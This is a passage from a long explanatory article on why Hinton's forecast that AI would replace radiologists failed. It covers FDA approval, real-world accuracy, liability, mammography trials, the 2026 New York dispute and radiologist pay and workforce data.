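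Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist who had helped design the Affordable Care Act, and his co-author Chockley repeated the warning in an article that listed three threats to radiology: machine learning, the movement of care out of hospitals, and changes in how doctors are paid. According to Radiology Business, they cited computer-aided detection as proof that machines could do "as well as or better than" experienced radiologists. This was poor evidence, because the mammogram software had performed badly outside trials.

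Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* objected that Emanuel had no expertise in radiology or machine learning. It also quoted Ng, who had told *The Economist* that a specialised radiologist might be in more danger from machines than their executive assistant.

Curtis Langlotz co-authored CheXNet but did not share this view. By 2019 he was predicting that radiologists who used AI would replace those who did not. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* quotes him as saying that "a human plus a machine is better than either one alone", and that this had been true since he began studying AI in the 1980s. The mammogram software is a counterexample to this claim. Langlotz expects a benefit because, as he told Knowable Magazine for *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, even a program that is more reliable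 than a radiologist on average will make some mistakes that a person would not. The benefit depends on the radiologist noticing those few mistakes among many correct answers.

Economists at the Toronto conference were already working on another objection. Ajay Agrawal, who founded the university's programme for start-ups, told the audience that AI would make prediction much cheaper. Prediction here means working out something unknown from data, such as whether a shadow is a tumour. He expected demand to fall for jobs that consist of prediction and to rise for jobs that need judgment. He developed the idea with Gans and Avi Goldfarb in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, which discusses Hinton's remark. They expected people to keep five roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term:

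- choosing which image to take
- using live images during medical procedures
- interpreting the machine's output
- training machines on new technologies
- deciding when to overrule the machine, perhaps because of information it does not have

Gans is pleased with how this passage has aged, and it does identify the weakness in treating reading images as the whole job. But it did not predict that radiologists would prosper. The book left open whether these roles would go to radiologists, other specialists, or people in a new occupation that combined radiology with pathology. It also did not estimate how many people the roles would employ, and the first role, choosing the image, takes up little of a radiologist's time.

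### Medical students

Some medical students seem to have taken the forecast seriously. According to Wachter, American radiology residencies had always been very competitive, but in 2020 graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of the places because students thought the career was too risky. By 2024, the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

This is weak evidence about Hinton's influence. Students choose a specialty for many reasons, including pay and job openings, and Hinton was one of several prominent people making the same prediction. The 41 percent is a share of places, and graduates of foreign medical schools can take the rest, so it does not show how far the number of trainees fell. The recovery came while AI was improving quickly. Wachter attributes it to high salaries and a surge in job advertisements, which suggests that students cared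 more about the jobs on offer than about forecasts. Still, Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement may put students off and make the shortage of radiologists worse.

### Hinton's later account

In 2025 Hinton discussed the forecast with the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he said that he had been right about the direction but wrong about the speed, and that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Hinton clarified he had been speaking only about image analysis. That fits his claim that deep learning would do better than radiologists, which was about reading images, but not his advice to stop training them or his remark that there were plenty already, since both concern how many radiologists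 a country needs.

He conceded more the following year. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a June interview on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two main reasons. The first was that health care is elastic, so when AI helps radiologists read scans faster and more cheaply, doctors order more. The second was that he had known too little about what radiologists do. His model for the job was a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Articles that reported the concession in September 2026, such as Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), quoted a clip from this interview.

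Elastic demand may explain less than Hinton suggests. He said that the radiologist's reading is a significant part of a scan's cost, but not all of it. If reading makes up 30 percent of the cost and AI lets each radiologist read 30 percent more scans, the cost of a scan falls by only about 7 percent. Demand would then need an elasticity of about 3.7 to keep the same number of radiologists employed. An elasticity that high is unlikely, so other causes, such as shorter waits for results or an ageing population, probably account for much of the growth in scans.

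Hinton still stands by most of his prediction about image reading. He told Kantrowitz that he had been "way early", and that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulting on a few difficult ones and continuing their other work, such as discussing treatment with patients. When Kantrowitz asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, Hinton said he didn't know for sure. Wachter suspects that medicine will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number to interpret far more scans, but that any job losses will take several decades.

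## Imaging AI in hospitals, 2017 to 2026: accuracy, approval and liability

Hinton's five years ran out in late 2021. By the end of that year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States, had authorised 475 AI devices, most of them for radiology, according to a consultancy's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). American hospitals bought some of these products but did not replace radiologists with them. The software did less in practice than its test scores suggested, and the rules on approval, payment and liability made it expensive or impossible to do without a doctor's signature.

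### One question at a time

Most of these products look for one finding in one type of scan. A hospital that used one program to check chest CTs for lung nodules would need another to find rib fractures on the same scans. Mousa points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Software platforms can run many programs at once, but they return separate answers, and the radiologist still has to work out what is wrong with the patient.

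About 60 percent of the products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Developers need many annotated examples, so they favour common scans with standard views. Ultrasound is harder because operators take the images from many angles.

In January 2026 the FDA cleared a broader Aidoc product that uses one underlying model to check abdominal CT scans for 14 conditions. In the company's study of the 11 new conditions, the software flagged an average of 97 percent of patients who had a condition (sensitivity) and did not flag an average of 98 percent of patients who didn't have it (specificity).

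Those are high scores, but false alarms add up when software checks for many conditions at once. If errors on the 11 conditions were independent, about one in five patients with none of them would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98^11). Errors on the same scan probably overlap, which would lower that share, but somebody has to check each alarm. Aidoc sells the product for triage, so it moves urgent scans up the queue and a radiologist still reads every scan.

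### Why accuracy drops at a new hospital

Mousa reports that an imaging program's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply its training data. In one study, a network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from a single hospital did substantially worse on X-rays from a different hospital.

Some drops of this kind come from overfitting, in which the network learns details peculiar to its training images. Others come from differences between hospitals, such as slightly different scanners or ways of recording data. If a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine only for its sickest patients, a network trained on its images can learn that pictures from that machine usually show pneumonia, and it will score well without learning much about lungs. The shortcut stops working at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. The chest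 drains that Oakden-Rayner found in images of collapsed lungs would cause the same problem.

Testing often fails to reveal such shortcuts. Of the products authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to train on clear images with an unambiguous diagnosis, usually agreed on by two or three experts, and leave out scans that are dark, blurred or at an odd angle. The programs therefore learn mostly from the cases doctors find easiest. In a 2022 study, a pneumonia program did worse when the disease was mild or when another lung condition looked similar. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

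An imaging program can be much less useful in a hospital than in a test, even if it performs equally well in both, because fewer of the hospital's patients have the disease. Programs that look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, have an average sensitivity of 0.88 and specificity of 0.86 across published studies. In a test set of 1,000 scans, half of them with clots, such a program would flag 440 scans correctly and 70 wrongly, so 86 percent of its alarms would be right. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients had clots, it would flag 88 scans correctly and 126 wrongly, and only 41 percent of its alarms would be right. A hospital therefore has to test each product on its own patients before relying on it.

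### Two routes to approval

The FDA requires more evidence for autonomous software than for assistive software because, with no doctor reading the scans, a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Assistive tools usually reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer of an autonomous tool must also show that the software will reject any image it cannot read reliably, such as a blurred one or one from an unusual scanner.

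By the end of 2025, 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list had taken the 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

Published counts of radiology AI products differ mainly because the FDA's list is growing so fast. Mousa gives over 700, and Health Imaging's *FDA has approved over 1,000 clinical AI applications* gives 758 at the end of 2024. AuntMinnie reports 1,094 a year later. The FDA's update of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to 29 June, lists 1,614 devices across all specialties. Radiology accounts for 135 of the 181 2026 decisions on the list, which brings its total to about 1,230.

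Far fewer than 1,230 different programs are reading scans, however. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 1,016 authorisations that found only 736 distinct devices, because updated versions often get their own entries. The list also includes ultrasound and MRI machines with built-in AI, and software that only sharpens an image.

FDA clearance is weak evidence that a product helps patients. A study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices and found that only six cited a randomised trial and three reported patient health outcomes. MIT researchers later searched for registered trials of cleared radiology products and found them for 0.3 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

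In 2025 the imaging company Harrison.ai proposed exempting several types of assistive radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have assessed the risks themselves and planned how to monitor their products after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026 (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). For one category of product, the agency had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared over several years, for reasons that included weak testing or weak results. Many of the manufacturers had previously won clearance for similar software.

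The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a program went wrong. The FDA disagreed, because the true diagnosis is often unknown when the doctor reads the scan. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, the doctor may need a biopsy to tell whether the mark is a false alarm. This weakens the common argument that doctors will catch the mistakes of assistive AI.

The FDA now lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application, describing future updates and how they will test them, so that they don't need a new clearance for each update. Of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, 30 had such a plan. For most products, retraining the software can still require another application, so hospitals may not be using the best available versions.

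### IDx-DR

The best-known autonomous product is an eye screener called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a specialist reviewing them. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA allowed on the market.

No similar product was on sale for comparison, so the company used a procedure called De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. It supported the application with a trial at ten primary care clinics. The FDA's conditions are narrow:

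- the patient must be an adult with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy
- the clinic must take two photographs centred on the macula, the middle of the retina, at a resolution of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels
- if glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils a picture, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist

These conditions work because the software looks for only one disease in one kind of photograph, and a patient it cannot assess can go to a specialist. A chest CT might show many different abnormalities, including some that nobody was looking for, so a program that checked for only one could not safely replace the radiologist who reads the whole scan.

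IDx-DR also did little to reduce anyone's work. Primary care clinics use it to screen patients who might otherwise not have had an eye examination, and it refers some of them to eye specialists. Hinton, by contrast, predicted that software would take over scans that radiologists already read.

### Signatures, fees and insurance

With an assistive tool, a licensed doctor has to read every scan and sign the report, however accurate the software is. The hospital can therefore save money only if the tool makes that doctor faster.

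Insurers seldom pay extra for the software. By mid-2024 Medicare had set a payment for only about ten of the AI devices on the FDA's list. Most hospitals therefore pay for the software out of their existing fees and recover the cost by reading more scans or avoiding expensive mistakes. A hospital that wanted software to report scans on its own would also need exceptions to the usual rules on billing and on who is qualified to interpret a scan.

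Malpractice insurance is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and in a 2024 survey cited by Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, more than 38 percent of radiologists said they had been sued for malpractice. An insurer can estimate how often an individual doctor will make a mistake, but a faulty program may repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. Mousa reports that standard contracts now often cover only reports that a doctor has reviewed, and quotes one with the wording "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". The insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

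IDx-DR's manufacturer took on the liability risk itself. It carries product liability insurance and promises to compensate a clinic for harm caused by the software's errors, provided that the clinic followed the FDA's conditions exactly. Such a promise is much less risky under tight conditions than it would be for software that reported on every CT scan in an emergency department.

Liability also affects how much time an assistive tool can save. In a 2026 interview with the health-care journal AJMC, the researcher Bernstein suggested that radiologists could read each image twice, once without the AI and once with it. This would protect their independent judgment, but the second reading takes time the software is supposed to save.

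### How radiologists use it

Estimates of how many radiologists use AI depend on what counts as use. Mousa cites a 2024 study in which 48 percent used it at all, and Issue Number One reports that about 30 percent used it routinely in 2025. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology group in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told the site that AI creates more work because he has to check its output: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI."

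The most careful experiment on the question found that AI did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote reading. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions:

| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
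|---|---|---|
| **No clinical history** | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| **Clinical history** | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The patient history included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, from a 2019 study, was trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined assessments of five experienced chest radiologists.

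Clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their answers towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

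new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a piece of evidence is among patients with a disease as among those without it. Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 0.25. The AI then gives a score that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Multiplying 0.25 by 4 gives odds of 1, or a 50 percent chance.

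This is correct only if the AI's score is independent of what the radiologist has already seen, but both are looking at the same X-ray. If the AI is reacting to the same faint shadow that led the radiologist to 20 percent, its score adds much less information. Among X-rays with that shadow, the score might be only 1.5 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The odds should then rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a 27 percent chance, so a radiologist who ends up at 50 percent has counted the shadow twice.

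The data suggest that radiologists made this double-counting mistake and also gave the AI too little weight overall. Underweighting alone would only reduce the AI's benefit, but double counting can make a radiologist's answer worse than it was without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case. For most patients, the best choice was a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom both together. This contradicts the usual advice, including Langlotz's, that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. It also conflicts with rules that favour assistance and make it hard to let software work alone. If training taught radiologists to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgement properly, many more patients would do best with both.

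The experiment used past cases with no patients at risk, and participants in an experiment have less time to get used to a tool than they would at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers five years of ordinary use of software for detecting pulmonary embolism. A large academic health system introduced the software at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022, and the data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, shows an orange alert and highlights the suspicious area.

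The radiologists agreed with 97 percent of the software's negative results and 84 percent of its positive ones. They rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12 percent in the second. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have checked less carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at a radiology company, told Knowable Magazine that hospitals should watch these rates, and that she would talk to a radiologist who accepted 99 percent of the answers from software that is right 95 percent of the time.

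The effect on productivity is harder to judge. The average time from ordering a scan to a diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, although the number of scans rose by 16 percent. The number of these scans per radiologist almost doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that the software probably improved workflow.

The doubling is not good evidence for this, though it may be right. If the number of scans rose by 16 percent and each radiologist read 96 percent more, about 41 percent fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. The hospitals may have given the work to a smaller group of specialists. Ten scans a month is also a tiny part of a radiologist's job, so the figures cannot show whether anyone's total output rose. For patients with a clot, the time from order to diagnosis, which includes waiting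 for the scanner, increased from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, even though the software was moving flagged scans to the front of the queue. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think radiologists were spending longer on those scans.

Research on whether AI saves time is mixed. A meta-analysis found that AI assistance cut reading time by 27 percent, but at a hospital that introduced similar software for lung clots, reporting was no faster nine months later.

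### Drafted reports

Newer products mark findings and also draft the report, which the radiologist corrects and signs. This could save more time than a program that answers one question, because radiologists have to write a report for every scan. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two generative AI tools that draft chest X-ray reports, one from Cognita and one from Aidoc. That status gives a product priority in the FDA's review but does not allow the company to sell it.

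Drafts could also make it harder for a radiologist to form an independent opinion. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, worries especially about trainees, who have not yet seen enough scans to recognise when a confident answer is wrong. If AI does the difficult part of the reading from the start of their training, they may never learn to do it themselves, which Wu calls "never-skilling". Wu suggests that trainees interpret each image before seeing the AI's interpretation.

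### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' reading work comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but screening programmes in Europe are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed only one radiologist.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in *The Lancet*:

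| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (found between screenings) | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether more women in the AI group would develop interval cancers, which include those that the radiologists had missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if the interval cancer rate was no more than 20 percent higher than under double reading. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI met this standard. The difference was 11 cancers, which could easily be chance in groups this large, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive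 and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12 percent as a reduction.

The rise in sensitivity does not show how many women benefited. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms in that time. Some women will have benefited from earlier treatment, while others may have had a slow cancer that would never have harmed them. Later screening rounds should help show which was more common.

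An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the screen-reading workload by 44 percent. If workload means the number of readings, about 88 percent of the mammograms must have had one reader instead of two, since dropping the second reader saves half the work. Each radiologist could then screen almost 80 percent more women.

American hospitals could not expect the same saving, because one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there. Under MASAI's rules a person still reads every image, so low-risk images would take an American radiologist as much time as before. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, said the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Even in Europe, if screening took up a tenth of a radiologist's time, a 44 percent saving would free only about 4 percent of the working day.

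Replacing the second reader, or both readers, would save more. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which compared these options on the same women. One radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2 percent fewer than two radiologists, which was close enough to meet the trial's standard, though the true difference could have been anywhere from 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more.

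Rules can prevent a screening programme from replacing a radiologist with software, however accurate the software is. In Germany, for example, two radiologists have to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

### The dispute in New York

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, told a panel organised by *Crain's New York Business*, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". He said regulation was the obstacle. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, he wanted AI to read breast screening images first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones, and he expected "major savings". He asked the other hospital leaders on the panel whether there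 was any reason not to push New York State to allow it. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital group with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer".

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that reading scans with AI alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council, the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, asked management to "value healers over algorithms" in its *Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz on AI replacing Radiologists* (2026).

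Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, which Katz once led, attacked the financial argument. In a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he said that radiologists' labour costs less than 1 percent of the system's $9.2 billion annual budget. The system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years, and Brunner argued that replacing every radiologist would not solve the problem. On his figures, doing so would save at most $92 million a year before software costs, or under 8 percent of the projected deficit. That would not close the deficit, but it is still a lot of money for a public hospital system.

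Another panellist, David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, had appeared to support Katz. He said that his hospitals' breast-imaging AI was "actually better than human beings" and that its negative results for low-risk women were wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

Westchester's figure is much lower than the Swedish trial would suggest. After two radiologists read each scan, about 18 women in 10,000 developed an interval cancer within two years. Westchester's low-risk patients should have fewer cancers than the Swedish women, but the gap may also come from how cancers were counted. A hospital that counts only the cancers a radiologist can see on the same scan leaves out those that appear later. Radiology Business does not report how Westchester calculated its figure.

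ScreenTrustCAD gives Katz's proposal for mammograms some support, so Suhail's claim is too sweeping for breast screening. But the proposal would go further than MASAI, because no person would look at most of the images. The result would depend heavily on the risk score below which nobody reads the scan, since a higher cut-off would save more money by sending fewer images to radiologists but would miss more cancers. Besides a change in New York's rules, hospitals would need a manufacturer to win FDA authorisation for its software to work without a doctor, and an insurer or the manufacturer to cover the software's mistakes. Evidence from screening mammograms, which are read to see whether a woman may have breast cancer, also doesn't justify replacing "a great deal" of radiologists, who read many other kinds of scan.

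Lubarsky later objected to headlines saying hospital leaders wanted to replace radiologists. According to DistilINFO's *AI Will Not Replace Radiologists, CEO Says*, he told an interviewer in April that he had been talking only about low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, which he said AI reads correctly 99.97 percent of the time. This differs from the measure he gave on the panel. A hospital doesn't know in advance which scans are negative, so it needs to know how often the AI is wrong when it gives a negative result.

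He said that he wanted radiologists to spend their time on difficult scans and that Westchester was "not getting rid of a single radiologist". It was turning patients away to its competitors because it had too few people to read their scans.

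## The radiologist labour market, 2016 to 2026

The number of radiologists working in the United States grew by about 9 percent between the end of 2017 and 2024, from 34,817 to 37,831. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) counts active radiologists in three groups. Radiology and diagnostic radiology grew from 27,719 doctors to 28,618, neuroradiology from 3,682 to 5,193, and interventional radiology, whose specialists perform procedures guided by images, from 3,416 to 4,020. The 2017 figures are from AAMC (2018), and the 2024 figures are from Becker's *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties*.

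The largest group grew by only 3 percent over those seven years, and AAMC's *What's your specialty* reported that it shrank by 2.4 percent between 2015 and 2021. Nearly all American radiology trainees now go on to train in a subspecialty, according to *An Ongoing Partnership*, a workforce summary from the American College of Radiology. That probably explains why most of the growth was in the two smaller groups.

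Two other counts cover different years. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported the number of radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients, and *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (Radiology Business, 2026) reported a study that counted all practising radiologists.

| Count | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active doctors, three groups (AAMC, Becker's) | 34,817 (2017) | 37,831 (2024) | +9% |
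| Enrolled in Medicare (Imaging Technology News) | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) | +17% |
| Practising radiologists (Radiology Business) | about 34,200 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | +12% |

None of these series has a figure for 2016, but if the Medicare count grew steadily, it was about 31,800 that year. The levels are uncertain by a few percent. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) also used Medicare records and counted 37,482 radiologists in 2023, 4 percent more than the table shows. All three series rise, but not much faster than the population. There were 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 Americans in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022.

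### Training places and departures

American hospitals kept training radiologists despite the advice to stop. Mousa reports a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024. RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) reports 1,241 for 2026, using data from the national programme that matches medical graduates with hospitals. With interventional radiology included, the totals are 1,412 for 2025 and 1,478 for 2026.

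Applicants still outnumber training places. In Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), the analyst Deng estimated that 81 percent of applicants won a place in 2025, up from 73 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2023. So the number of places has limited the intake more than students' interest has. The gap is closing, and programmes offered more places and drew fewer applicants in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

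Radiology training programmes offered a third more places in 2025 than in 2010, but the workforce has grown much more slowly than the intake. One reason is that new places take five or six years to produce a radiologist. The other is that more radiologists are leaving. According to Imaging Technology News' *Study Looks at Attrition Rate in Radiology Workforce* (2025), 1.1 percent of radiologists left the workforce in 2014 and 2.5 percent in 2022. In a workforce of 36,000, that increase means about 500 more departures each year, which is more than the growth of about 360 in the yearly intake between 2010 and 2025.

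Retirement probably does not explain most of the increase, because radiologists were about as old as other American doctors. In 2017, 45 percent of radiologists across the AAMC's three groups were 55 or older, almost the same share as for American doctors in general. The share was 52 percent in the largest group, but the neuroradiologists and interventional radiologists were much younger. The pandemic cannot explain most of the increase either, because the rate had reached 2.0 percent by 2019. ACR suggests burnout as a cause. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists have more scans to read every year, for lower fees, and get "really, really burnt out". If this is right, each departure makes others more likely, because it leaves more scans for the remaining radiologists.

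Hospitals cannot fill the gap with other staff because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading.

### Pay and vacancies

Mousa puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, while Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000, from a survey by the medical website Medscape. The higher figure was up 9 percent from the year before, which implies average pay of about $524,000 in 2024. Mousa's figure therefore appears to come from the previous edition of the survey, which was published in 2025 but covered 2024 earnings.

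Mousa adds that $520,000 was 48 percent more than the 2015 average, which was therefore about $351,000. US consumer prices rose by about a third over the period, so the real increase was roughly 12 percent, or 20 percent if the comparison ends at $571,000. Other sources give lower figures. AuntMinnie's *The state of radiology* cites a trade survey in which the average base salary was $473,000 in 2024, and an official median of "$115+" an hour, or about $239,000 for a full-time year. The plus sign means that the median is above the highest hourly wage the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes, so most radiologists earn more than $239,000.

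Employers are also advertising many jobs. RadBoard.io, a recruitment site for radiologists, counted 7,469 open postings in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. That is about one posting for every five radiologists in the country, and five times the yearly intake of trainees. The count probably overstates the number of vacancies, since a company hiring remote readers can advertise one job in several places, and a recruitment site benefits from talk of a shortage. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, cites Indeed data showing more radiology jobs in 2025 than in 2020. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the pandemic had cut hiring in 2020.

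Pay and vacancies are nevertheless better evidence of demand than headcount is. The number of radiologists in 2026 depends mostly on how many people started training around 2020 and how many have left since, and hospitals can change neither quickly. Suppose hospitals want g percent more radiologists than before at any given level of pay. Let h be the percentage by which they cut back when pay rises by 1 percent, and let a be the percentage by which the number of available radiologists rises. Pay goes up until the two sides match:

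change in pay = g ÷ (a + h)

change in headcount = a × g ÷ (a + h)

If g is 12 and h is 0.5, both made-up values, and a is 0.1 because training takes years, then pay rises by 20 percent and headcount by only 2 percent. In an occupation that people can enter within months, a might be 2, and then pay would rise by about 5 percent and headcount by nearly 10 percent. If AI had instead cut hospitals' need for radiologists by 12 percent, most would still have been working, but their pay would have dropped and the job advertisements would have disappeared. Hinton's forecast was therefore compatible with slow growth in headcount, but not with rising pay and thousands of open posts.

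Radiologists are paid more partly because they do more work. Radiology caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to *Journal of the American College of Radiology* figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. If that measures total scans, and the number of radiologists grew by about 9 percent over a similar period, each radiologist was reading about 15 percent more scans. Real pay rose by about as much, so hospitals and insurers may be paying hardly more per scan than they did a decade ago.

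### Britain's shortage

Every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS) replied to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which makes the link between scans and staff easier to follow in the British figures. At the end of 2025 the NHS had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants (senior specialists), 4.3 percent more than a year earlier. Complex scans such as CT and MRI grew by 9 percent in England in the latest year. Over five years, consultant numbers grew by an average of 3.9 percent a year and complex scans by 5.9 percent.

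The College, which represents radiologists, estimates that the NHS needs another 2,313 full-time consultants, a shortfall of 32 percent, and that the shortfall will reach 40 percent by 2030. These estimates are based on the number of consultants needed for safe care, which can differ widely from the number of posts hospitals are trying to fill. In 2025, 38 percent of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share of the year before, so many hospitals that were short of radiologists could not hire any.

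The NHS spent £362 million in 2025 on outside reading companies, overtime and temporary doctors. The Royal College of Radiologists equates this to the salaries of 3,033 consultants, at about £119,000 each. Throughout 2025, 22 percent of patients waited more than six weeks for a scan, against a target of 1 percent. In 2024/25, hospitals missed the 28-day reporting deadline for more than a million scans.

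Three-quarters of British departments now use AI, but only one in five say it has reduced their workload. Among those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters report no change. Just 11 percent use it to draft reports, where the College sees more room to save time.

### How much of the day goes on reading

Defenders of the profession often point out that reading images takes only about 36 percent of a radiologist's day. The figure comes from the Vancouver study described earlier, which covered 154 hours over 20 working days. According to AuntMinnie, the radiologists spent another 43.8 percent of their time supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching, attending meetings, advising other doctors and caring for patients. Choosing how to scan patients took 12.7 percent and personal time 7.1 percent. Other health workers interrupted them six times an hour on average.

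The researchers left out interventional radiologists, whose procedures would have lowered the share of time spent reading. But they observed only hospital staff, on shifts that began at 8 a.m. and ended by 5 p.m. A reader commenting on Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work entirely from home, see no patients and seldom speak to other doctors. These radiologists may spend almost the whole day reading. Chang worked night shifts for a decade, reading 150 to 200 studies in each. If a shift lasted ten hours, that would leave three or four minutes per study, including time for all other work.

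Remote reading is also growing. The Royal College of Radiologists counts 654 British consultants who work mainly for remote-reading companies, more than twice as many as five years earlier, and estimates that three in ten NHS consultants do some of this work part-time. By its figures, the average NHS consultant spends 48 percent of their time reporting on scans, well above the Vancouver figure.

Under the time-saving formula given earlier, if reading takes up 36 percent of the day, as in Vancouver, doubling its speed lets one radiologist handle about 22 percent more cases. The gain is much larger when reading takes up more of the day. The table shows, for three different shares, how many radiologists hospitals would need for the same number of scans if they employed 100 before. The third row uses 80 percent, which Langlotz tested because he suspected that the existing time studies over-represented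 teaching hospitals.

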